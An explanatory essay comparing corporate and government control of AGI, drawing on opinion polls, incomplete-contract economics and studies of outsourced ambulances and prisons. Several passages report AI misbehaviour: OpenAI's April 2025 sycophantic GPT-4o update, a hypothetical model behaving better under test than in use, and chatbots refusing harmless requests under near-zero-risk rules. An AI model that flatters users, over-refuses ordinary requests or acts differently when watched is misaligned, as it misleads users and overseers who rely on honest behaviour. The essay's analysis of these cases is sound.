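# Corporate and Government Control of AGI: How Each Owner's Incentives Diverge from the Public Interest

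## What corporate and government control mean, and how to judge the public interest

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define it as AI with intelligence comparable to humans', and call AI that surpasses humans artificial superintelligence. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and governments increasingly see it as a source of national power. Whoever controls the first such systems will decide who can use them, for what purposes and at what price, and how much testing they undergo before release. A company and a government would make those decisions under different pressures, and neither is guaranteed to choose what serves everyone else.

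### Control, ownership and incentive

Control of an AI system is the power to decide what to train it to do, who may use it, and when to release it or stop it. Ownership is the legal right to the system's profits and to make any decision about it that law or contract leaves open. Law and contract may leave many decisions open or very few, so one party can own a system while another controls it. An incentive is anything that rewards or penalises a decision-maker for a choice, such as a share price or an election, whatever that person's stated values.

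Suppose a company pays to train a model and owns it outright, and the legislature then passes a licensing law. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes proposals of this kind, which would let only licensed operators run the most capable models, or let developers train and deploy them only at certified national centres. The company would still own the model and collect the revenue, but a government office would decide who may run it. The law would not change either side's incentives. The company's managers would still gain from more sales, and the officials would still take the blame if something went wrong.

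The public can also own part of a company without controlling it. A public fund could hold half of a company's stock and receive half of its dividends while the same executives continue to choose what to train.

Corporate control means that a company's managers and directors make the decisions, and government control means that officials make them, whoever holds the shares. Most real arrangements mix the two. Nationalization, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, is the extreme case. In soft nationalization, companies stay privately owned while the state gains control over them through orders, contracts, licences or shares. Any of these arrangements can be judged by its divergence, meaning the gap between the choice that best serves the controller and the choice that best serves the public. A selfish controller does no harm where the two choices coincide, as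 when a company profits by selling a better medicine.

### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies in the United States, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build and run the most capable models. China's strongest developers are also companies, but the state directs them more closely. Sargent and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a developer whose models have close ties to a foreign government. No national government is publicly known to run a frontier project. A secret one is conceivable but would be hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and they think it likely that rival countries can see much of what goes on.

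In May 2025, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, described several possible futures. In one, a "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and to establish control over its development worldwide. Another, "Light-Touch", resembled the situation at the time, with private developers and limited government intervention. They doubted that Light-Touch could last, because they expected governments to step in once AI became important enough militarily and economically.

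Eighteen months later the companies still set the pace. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for slower development that autumn, and that the Trump administration rejected the idea. The dispute was about what private developers should do, and it involved no government system. This is some evidence that the companies hold control, but little evidence of how long they will keep it.

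### Three tests of the public interest

Nearly every government, and nearly every company with a mission statement, claims to serve the public interest. Three tests of that claim help compare them: how widely the benefits spread, how much protection people have from harm, and how much say they have.

They also roughly match concerns people express when asked. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey described "Expert-level AI" in terms close to AGI, then listed possible reasons for and against building it. Among respondents, 75% considered providing education and healthcare regardless of location or income a good reason to build it. The danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to build it according to 64%, and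 63% said the same of a massive concentration of wealth and power. Because respondents were reacting to a list, the figures do not show what they would have raised unprompted.

The spread of benefits is the easiest of the three to measure. Statisticians could track the price of access, the share of households or countries that can use the best models rather than last year's, and how the new income is divided among workers, shareholders and the government. But someone still has to decide whose benefits count. A system that made every American richer and nobody else would easily pass a national test but fail a global one, because it would leave out most of humanity.

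Americans are divided on whether to coordinate AGI internationally. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 49% favor international coordination and 41% want the United States to keep full control of its AI trajectory. American opinion also does not represent the world's. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of a range of countries, only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, and in many countries more people were equally concerned and excited than mainly concerned. Only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half in the United States, so some places do not yet have much settled opinion to consult.

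Protection from harm is harder to measure. External harm, which falls on people other than the one who profits from causing it, matters most for comparing controllers. Regulators could count incidents, publish the results of independent safety tests, and add up the damages that developers pay to injured people. These methods work tolerably for frequent harms but badly for catastrophes, because a clean record doesn't show whether a developer was careful or lucky.

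The dispute here is mostly about time, because delay harms people who are ill now, while haste endangers people who are not yet born. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. At least four in ten must therefore have given both answers. These answers are consistent, but they don't settle how many months of delayed cures a given reduction in risk is worth, and a survey can't include future people.

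An observer would judge how much say people have by rules more than outcomes. The questions are whether voters, courts or a legislature can overturn a decision, whether the controller must publish it with reasons, and how long a reversal takes. Concentration of power, where a few people can make decisions for many without effective checks, fails this test even if everyone is prosperous and safe.

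One objection is that having a say matters less than good results, and that people often want things that are bad for them. The usual compromise is to ask what people would want if they knew more, but the Bryson Gillette survey shows that the answer can depend on how knowledge is measured. Respondents who scored well on questions about current AI capabilities most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop Expert-level AI, while low scorers most often chose technology companies. Informed opinion therefore seems to favour outside control. But frequent users and people in the technology industry, who also know something about AI, were more open to company involvement than other respondents.

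The tests can conflict. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under a US National Project and high under Light-Touch, because a single project can limit who gets dangerous capabilities. They reverse the ranking for the risk of a bad and lasting political order, which they rate as high under the national project and middling under Light-Touch. They rate the risk of losing human control over AI as high under both. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour an international halt, but the trade-off does not depend on that preference. Restricting access protects people from some users but makes them more dependent on whoever controls that access.

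### What Americans say they want

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast". About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China.

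*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five surveys for Our World in Data, suggests that question wording greatly affects how far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones, but not which are more common. All five surveys used random samples; Roser left out polls of panels that anyone can join. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Of the whole sample, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose a middle answer that Pew offered. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults by telephone in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and found a much narrower split of 55% to 34%. Hendrix found a similar range in five national polls from 2026 on the pace of AI, in which between 55% and 77% said that it was moving too fast or should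 slow down.

Some of the most striking poll figures come from questions that are easy to agree with. Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but a person can agree to that while thinking the chance is small. A more practical finding from the same poll is that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies.

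The largest survey on who should be in charge is by Anthropic (2026), with 51,993 people aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025. Asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 15% named AI companies, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies and 43% independent experts. Anthropic, an AI company, paid for the survey, but its own industry came last, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain the result. The 5-point gap between companies and the federal government is much smaller than the gap between either and the experts. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that independent experts outside government and industry are the top choice as regulators.

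Sargent and colleagues asked more directly about control. In March and April 2025, they used the RAND Corporation's survey panel to ask 2,000 US adults "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, allowing one answer each. Among the named options, respondents favoured multinational and public-private partnerships over both the US government and private firms, but the most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpreted that answer as having no opinion, though it could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, and a fifth of Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

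The list of options in a poll can also change which one comes first. When a Fox News poll asked voters who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. Together, the three government options had 61%, more than twice the industry's share.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 52% chose Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. The five-point lead is within sampling error for a poll of that size, but the change since 2019, when big government led by 58% to 35%, is far outside it.

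In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of 1,330 adult US citizens thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. But wanting the law to bind AI companies is different from wanting officials to run the models, and most Americans doubt that government policy will even ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Public ownership does get support when pollsters ask about it. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% favour making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund. Such a fund would redirect profits, but whether it would also shift control depends on what votes the shares carry and who casts them. The polls therefore show dissatisfaction with corporate control but not much of a mandate for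 government control.

### Why good intentions do not settle the matter

Some leaders are surely trustworthy, but that isn't enough reason to approve of an arrangement that will outlast them. Chief executives answer to boards and investors, and presidents leave office, while the models, data centres and legal powers pass to their successors. Anyone who approves of an arrangement because of its current leader is also accepting those successors without knowing who they will be.

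A leader who keeps the job may still lose to a rival. Racing means cutting safety or deliberation to reach a capability first. If one developer spends six extra months on testing and its competitors do not, customers, investors and staff may move to the competitors, leaving the careful developer with less influence over what the world gets. Bengio and colleagues note that *perceived* competitive pressure may make a developer less cautious, which is worse in a way, since it can happen when no rival is close. Governments face the same pressure. In September 2026, Donald Trump said the United States should keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins".

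That episode also shows that sincere concern has limited effect when the people who hold it don't make the final decision. Each executive who asked for a slower pace could have slowed their own company, but they could not bind their rivals, and the administration that could have tried declined to. The executives' motives are also open to question, since a rule that slows every company can protect the ones already ahead. Inside a government, officials can be overruled more directly, as when one who wants another month of testing is ordered to release the system now.

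Leaders' intentions still have some effect. A company with a long lead, or a government with a secure majority and no close foreign rival, has room to give up some advantage for the public's sake, and a leader who cares about the public will use that room more than one who doesn't. Incentives determine how much room there is and how long it lasts. Good intentions also don't settle which public a leader should serve. A leader who puts fellow citizens first and one who puts humanity first could both be sincere, but they would release different systems to different people.

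## How ownership shapes effort that no contract can specify

Even well-meaning leaders of an AGI project have to rely on hundreds or thousands of staff, who decide every day how carefully to check a dataset, how long to keep testing and whether an odd result is worth reporting. No law, contract or job description can spell out all of these choices in advance. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in prisons, ambulance services and power plants, where public and private owners often do nearly the same job.

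### Two chains of delegation

In a company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints executives, and the executives direct the staff. In a democracy, voters elect a legislature, the legislature creates and funds an agency, and the agency's managers direct the staff. At each step, people delegate decisions to others who know more about the work and want something slightly different from it.

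Suppose a tester at an AI company finds signs that a new model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use. The tester tells a manager, who wants to launch on time and writes that the team is looking into some anomalies. The chief executive's next report to the board has one page on safety, and the directors, most of whom have other jobs, can't easily tell what it leaves out. Shareholders see revenue figures. Nobody has lied, but the people who could replace the management know nothing about the finding.

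In a government laboratory, the tester's manager may worry about next year's budget instead of a launch date, but has much the same reason to play the problem down. The agency then reports to a legislative committee, in closed session if the work is secret, and voters may not hear about the problem for decades. Staff who warn the public also risk more, because leaking state secrets can mean prison, while breaking a company's confidentiality agreement usually means a lawsuit.

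Discipline weakens at different points in companies and government agencies. Shareholders can sell as soon as they dislike what a company does, and a firm that breaks the law can lose more in market value than it pays in fines (Konisky and Teodoro 2016, *When Governments Regulate Governments*). But someone who owns a tiny fraction of the stock has little reason to study the company closely. Government agencies seldom face a competitor or the threat of closure. Their managers answer to elected officials, voters and professional peers who want different things, so it is often unclear whether an agency has failed. Voters can punish a government only every few years, and they must judge its handling of AI together with everything else it did.

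A company's managers are usually held more closely to what its shareholders want than a democratic government's officials are to what the public wants. But even perfect accountability to shareholders would serve only the shareholders, and everyone else would count only as customers or as people who might sue. A democratic government is accountable to the public, or at least to its own citizens, but much of what they want is lost between the voters and the officials who act for them.

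When a government hires a company, the relationship between them is itself a weak point. In June 1995 a riot broke out at an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which ESMOR, a private company, ran for the US Immigration and Naturalization Service. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract turned out to allow, and gave them less training than the contract required. It also told its guards not to share information with the government officials on site, and encouraged the agency to reassign an officer who had complained months before the riot. The agency did not do all it could to enforce the contract.

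### A model of unwritten quality

The ESMOR case comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* by Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), who asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private company. They note that if contracts could cover everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could give the same instructions to an employee or a contractor and get the same result. Ownership matters because someone has to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

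In their model, a manager runs a facility such as a prison. The government and the manager agree on a basic service and a fixed price, and the manager then looks for ways to change the service. Effort *e* cuts costs by *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, and the contract is too vague to forbid it. Effort *i* improves quality, and the improvement is worth *β(i)* after subtracting the cost of implementing it. Each unit of effort also costs the manager one unit of money. Both sides can observe all of this, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract can't reward or punish it directly.

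A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps the whole saving and leaves the public with the damage. But the owner must negotiate with the government to get a higher price for better quality, and Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally.

A public employee needs permission for either kind of change. The officials who give it weigh the saving against the damage, which is the main advantage of public ownership. But they can replace the employee and still get part of the idea's benefit. The share they can't get without that employee is *λ* (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. The employee can bargain only over that share, and receives half of it.

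Managers keep adding effort until one more unit would bring them exactly what it costs, which is 1. If *c′*, *b′* and *β′* stand for the saving, damage and quality gain from that last unit, the conditions are:

| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

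The private owner cuts costs too much because *b′* is missing from the owner's condition, and improves quality too little because the government gets half of the gain. The public employee does too little of both. Private provision is therefore always cheaper in this model, but its quality can be better or worse.

Public ownership is better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either quality improvements matter little or employees are hard to replace (λ close to 1). Private ownership is better when cost-cutting does little damage. It is also better when there is little to cut and employees are easy to replace, because the private owner's stronger incentive to improve quality then outweighs the harm from cost-cutting.

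The owner in the model also manages the facility, whereas large companies usually separate the two roles. Hart and colleagues argue that the excessive cost-cutting would remain, since shareholders and managers can divide the savings and ignore the damage. The effect on quality improvements is harder to predict. A manager whom scattered shareholders cannot replace may have more reason to innovate than a public employee, but has to share the gains with the shareholders and the government.

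### How the ranking can flip

A numerical example shows how much depends on the damage. Let c = 4√e and β = 4√i, so that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, and let λ = ½. The table compares mild damage, b = 2√e, with severe damage, b = 3.5√e. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage grows at least in proportion to effort. Square roots break that assumption, but savings minus damage still has diminishing returns, so the conditions still pick out the right answers.)

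| | Best for society | Private owner | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality effort, both cases | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cost-cutting effort, mild damage | 1 | 4 | 0.06 |
| **Net benefit, mild damage** | **5** | **3** | **2.19** |
| Cost-cutting effort, severe damage | 0.06 | 4 | 0.004 |
| **Net benefit, severe damage** | **4.06** | **0** | **1.78** |

The private owner does the same thing in both cases, since the damage falls on someone else. With mild damage, the owner saves 8, harms the public by 4 and spends 4 on effort, so cost-cutting yields no net gain and the whole benefit of 3 comes from better quality. With severe damage, the harm rises to 7 and cost-cutting produces a net loss of 3, which cancels the gain from better quality. The public employee hardly cuts costs and achieves a modest result in both cases. Private and public ownership do equally well when b is about 2.5√e, where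 damage cancels roughly five-eighths of the savings.

The ranking also depends on λ. If the employee were irreplaceable (λ = 1), public ownership would beat private ownership even with mild damage, producing 3.75.

### Skipped tests and better safety methods

In an AI laboratory, the clearest example of cost-cutting effort is finding tests to skip. A team might find it can drop a third of its pre-release checks without any visible change in the product. The saving *c* is the wages and time the checks would have taken, and the damage *b* is the added chance that a fault gets through and hurts someone. Quality effort would include inventing better safety methods, such as a more reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers.

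The model applies to regulation as well as purchasing. Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy is an incomplete contract, so a licence to build AGI would leave gaps, as a contract to run a prison does. The licence could require a company to test whether its system helps people make weapons, but it could hardly specify how imaginative the testers should be or when a puzzling result justifies another month of work.

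Unlike prison contractors, AI companies have many customers, who can leave. Hart and colleagues show that if buyers can judge quality and suppliers compete fully, a private supplier has exactly the right incentives, because any drop in quality lowers the price it can charge. Competition should work reasonably well for speed or accuracy, which users notice. It works much less well for harm to third parties, because someone defrauded with the help of a model isn't the customer paying for it.

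If customers won't pay for other people's safety, the owner may get much less than half of what better safety methods are worth. In the mild-damage example, public ownership does better than private ownership when the owner's share falls below about a third. A legal duty to compensate victims would raise that share by making the owner bear some of the damage.

Under public ownership, much depends on λ, which is hard to estimate for AGI. Top AI researchers are scarce and therefore hard to replace, which suggests a high value. But civil service pay scales could stop them from bargaining for a share of what their ideas are worth, and in the model an employee with nothing to gain makes no effort. This prediction is too bleak because people also work out of pride and concern for others, motives the model leaves out under both public and private ownership. If AI systems came to do most of the research,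 individual employees would be easier to replace and λ would fall.

### When the assumptions fail

Hart and colleagues assume that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves (c′ − b′ ≥ 0). They call this assumption important and acknowledge that it could be false in practice, for example if a contractor failed to train its guards. For AGI it is probably the least realistic part of the model, because skipping a test might save a few million dollars and contribute to a catastrophe.

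If b = 6√e in the example, society would want no cost-cutting. The public employee would do none, because officials would refuse permission, and the net benefit under public ownership would be 1.75. A private owner who kept cutting costs would produce a net loss of 5. The government could pay the owner not to use a harmful shortcut, but that would reward the owner for finding more. Suing afterwards would not be enough either if the damage exceeded the company's assets.

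The model also assumes that the two sides can bargain once they see what has happened. Hart and colleagues discuss cases where relying on such bargaining would be dangerous. If a private company owned a country's nuclear weapons, it could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid. A general might try the same thing, but the government could dismiss a suspect general early. With a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. They also argue that nobody can specify in advance what foreign policy work will involve, so a private contractor could charge the government every time the government changed its policy.

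They reach the opposite conclusion about *making* weapons, which they think private companies should do because a government can test whether a missile meets its specification and because innovation matters a great deal. AGI could resemble either case. A government that buys a model to translate documents can test what it gets, much as it can with a missile. If the same company's systems were planning military operations or running a ministry, the government would depend on it far more and would have little time to negotiate in a crisis. This is a reason for public control of some *uses* of AGI, which doesn't require the state to build the system.

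The basic model also assumes that the government shares society's aims, apart from the manager's own interests. Hart and colleagues later relax this assumption. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a company will pay a bribe for a valuable contract, while a worker will pay little for a job that officials can take away. A politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs will privatise too little. Lazy politicians tend to make privatisation worse, since they write bad contracts, fail to enforce them and lock the government into them.

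The result in the example changes little if officials don't care about the damage. When the damage is severe, public ownership would still produce 1.75, compared with 1.78 if officials care and 0 under the private owner. Most of the benefit of public ownership in this case comes from the employee's weak incentive to cut anything, and very little comes from the officials' concern for the public.

If a state's officials want to watch or silence their critics, they will count a better surveillance tool as an improvement in quality, and staff will put their effort into building it. The officials' right to refuse permission then protects only the officials. The model supports public ownership only if a court, legislature or electorate can overrule them.

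### Comparing real owners with real owners

A selfish company will usually look bad next to a government that wants only what society wants. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised this kind of comparison as the "nirvana" approach, in which someone finds a gap between a real institution and an ideal one and concludes that the real one is inefficient.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds the same mistake in AI policy. People point out that profit distorts companies' decisions and conclude that the government should have more control, without asking whether officials have the expertise, information or speed to do better. Demsetz also complained that reformers ignore the drawbacks of a reform and imagine people behaving better than they do. As an example of ignored drawbacks, Zhang cites Chinese rules on generative AI that set a standard of nearly zero risk, which makes chatbots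 more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Defenders of companies can make the same mistake by assuming an ideal market. Zhang writes that under "sufficient market forces" AI companies will keep making their systems safer of their own accord, but real markets may not put enough pressure on companies when customers can't see a risk or when other people bear it. A fair comparison would set a company with distracted directors and impatient investors against an agency that has a backlog and answers to politicians. Studies of other industries come closer to this because they examine how both kinds of owner behave in practice.

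### Ambulances and prisons

Perhaps the cleanest test of the model comes from Stockholm, where private firms and a public company both run ambulances. Dispatchers generally send the nearest available ambulance, whoever owns it. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) uses records from 2009 to 2016 to compare patients who called from the same area of about 190 by 140 metres, so that chance largely determined which kind of ambulance came.

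The private firms were cheaper and did better on what their contracts measured, reaching patients 7% faster. But their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, an increase of 0.42 percentage points on a base of 31%. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this caused about 420 additional deaths per year of service. Private crews left 32% more patients at home and more often judged patients less seriously ill, although the two groups of patients were similar. Private and public crews did not differ on cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss. The private firms relied more on overtime and temporary staff and gave less training on the job. By a conservative estimate, the value of the lost life was nearly twice the most that outsourcing could have saved.

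Hart and colleagues predicted roughly this pattern of good results on written targets and worse results on unwritten ones. An AI developer could similarly do well on every test named in its licence while its staff became less careful about everything else. The size of the effect carries over less well, because ambulance patients can't choose their provider and ambulance firms have less room than AI companies to invent something much better. Knutsson and Tyrefors also warn that the result may not hold where government works badly. They could detect a 1.4% change because Stockholm's ambulances answer well over 100,000 calls a year, and nobody will have that many AGI projects to compare.

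Better contracts might close the gap. Stockholm has since changed its requirements, and *Procure Better*, a project at Sweden's Research Institute of Industrial Economics (IFN), is examining whether more expert buyers can solve the problem or whether some services are inherently unsuited to outsourcing.

Competition can also reverse the result. The website Healthcare Economist describes a study by Bergman and colleagues (2016), who found that death rates fell when Swedish municipalities opened elderly care to private providers. Mortality is difficult to write into a care contract, so this finding counts against any simple rule that private owners neglect what the contract doesn't specify. However, families can often tell whether a care home is good and have time to look, while people will find it much harder to judge how safe an AGI system is.

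Hart and colleagues used prisons as their main example in 1997 but had little systematic evidence. Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, later studied Mississippi, which paid private prisons a daily fee for each occupied bed and required them to be at least 10% cheaper than public ones. The state filled private beds first, so when a private prison opened or closed, an inmate's chance of being sent there changed for reasons unrelated to the inmate. Using 26,593 sentences from 1996 to 2004, Mukherjee found that private-prison inmates served about 90 extra days, or 4.8% of the average sentence. The extra days cost about half of what private contracting was supposed to save. It was unclear whether private prisons raised or lowered reoffending, with a plausible range from a fall of 5.7 percentage points to a rise of 9.1.

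The daily fee gave the prisons a reason to keep people longer, but a state parole board controlled release, using the same process for every inmate. The delay probably occurred because private prisons recorded more breaches of prison rules, which count against an inmate at a parole hearing. In *American capitalism and incarceration* (2021), an interview with the American Economic Association, Mukherjee attributed the additional breaches mainly to high turnover, which left inexperienced guards in charge. Private guards earned about $35,000 a year, compared with about $50,000 for public guards.

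This applies fairly well to AGI. A company can overlook dangers without an executive ordering anyone to ignore them, because a safety team that is underpaid, overworked or constantly losing people will miss things. A public laboratory on a tight budget could have the same trouble. Mukherjee makes a similar point about prisons. The real alternative to a private prison is a public one run by "fallible humans", who may also want full beds because their budgets and jobs depend on occupancy.

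### How public bodies treat written rules

Private firms did well on written targets in Stockholm, and broader evidence suggests that public bodies are worse at obeying written rules. Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private owners' compliance with two US environmental laws, adjusting for differences such as size, location and past violations. Their records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

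Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to break air-pollution rules in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be serious or persistent violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and 29% more violations of the rules on testing and reporting. The absolute gaps were small, at about one percentage point for power plants and hospitals and one extra health violation per water utility every 50 years. When the analysis included every type of facility covered by the air-pollution data, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

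Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the rules. Other differences in enforcement pointed the same way but could have been due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by how hard it is for public bodies to comply and for regulators to punish them. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise the money. A regulator that fines a public hospital takes money from the public it is trying to protect, and it can't realistically threaten to close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies can also turn to political allies for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam in breach of environmental law, but then got an exemption from Congress.

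These findings complicate the case for a state AGI laboratory. Hart and colleagues show why public ownership can reduce damage that no rule covers. But the laboratory would still need rules, and another part of the same government would have to enforce them. That regulator could hardly threaten to shut down a project that the president or the military regarded as essential. A company would also have allies in Congress, but a regulator could fine it or suspend its licence without taking money from taxpayers.

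The comparison is limited because most of the public bodies in the study were local, and a town's water department has neither the money nor the secrecy of a national weapons programme. Generous funding might remove one reason for breaking the rules, but secrecy would make violations harder to find. Konisky warns in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatisation can reduce accountability, and suggests instead giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply. For a state AGI laboratory, that might mean a testing budget that its managers can't spend on anything else, though this would not make the regulator any more willing to punish a fellow agency.

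## How the pursuit of profit shapes an AI system

A private AI laboratory has to pay for its testing out of sales, or out of money from investors who expect sales later. It therefore has a stronger reason to please its customers and investors than to look after anyone else. This affects a model indirectly, through the measures managers choose for training. They pick measures that tend to rise with revenue, such as users' ratings or how often people come back, and training makes the model do more of whatever raises them, whether or not it helps the user.

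### What each kind of customer pays for

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earns money from consumer subscriptions, business products, usage fees and advertising, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, as EconoTimes reports in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

A ChatGPT subscription costs $8, $20 or $200 a month, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Within a tier, subscribers pay the same however much they use it, while every answer costs OpenAI money to produce. OpenAI gains when people renew and gains little from an extra hour of chat, so it has an incentive to build a model that people feel is worth the price. That feeling is a fairly good guide to the model's quality when it writes a program, since the user can run the program and see whether it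 works, but a poor one when it gives advice about a marriage.

Selling to businesses rewards accuracy more reliably than consumer ratings do, because businesses can try several models on their own work, count the errors and switch supplier. But they often pay by volume, which gives the seller a mild reason to make answers longer than necessary. A bigger problem is that the buyer may not be the person who talks to the model. For example, a travel site that installs a booking assistant wants profitable bookings, while its customers want cheap flights.

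Advertising lets a company earn money from users who pay nothing. This income grows with the number of conversations in which an advertisement fits, so the company gains from frequent use, especially shortly before a purchase.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a clear public account of how training a model to do well on a measure can make it behave badly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering. The updated model would validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

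OpenAI shapes its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

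The review before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, and a comparison of ratings and usage patterns suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

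OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue, and a government that trained a public chatbot on citizens' satisfaction scores could make the same mistake. But a company has an additional reason to trust thumbs-up ratings, because users who like a product tend to keep using it and some of them pay. The quick reversal is evidence in OpenAI's favour. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could see what was wrong. A model that flattered people a little less might have stayed in service for much longer.

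OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad "personality", even when user tests look good. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether it keeps that promise in a close case.

### How much people like flattery

Whether a company would lose money by removing flattery depends on how users respond to flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for general advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers, who approved in 39% of cases. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had blamed the writer in every post they chose, but the models sided with the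 writer in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of flattery. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with either a flattering or a non-flattering version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the flattering version gave 25% higher ratings of how right they were and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants read about an invented dispute. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference.

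Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering model. In the 2025 preprint, which covered two of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues reported that people rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Training on those ratings would make a model more flattering, and a developer that removed the flattery could expect some users to like the product less.

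The 13% figure probably overstates the loss from honesty. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the unflattering version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared flattery with condemnation, and a tactful adviser who mentioned the other person's side might have lost much less of the user's goodwill. The study also recorded people's intentions just after a single conversation, so it can't show whether they came back or grew tired of being praised.

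### When somebody else pays for the answer

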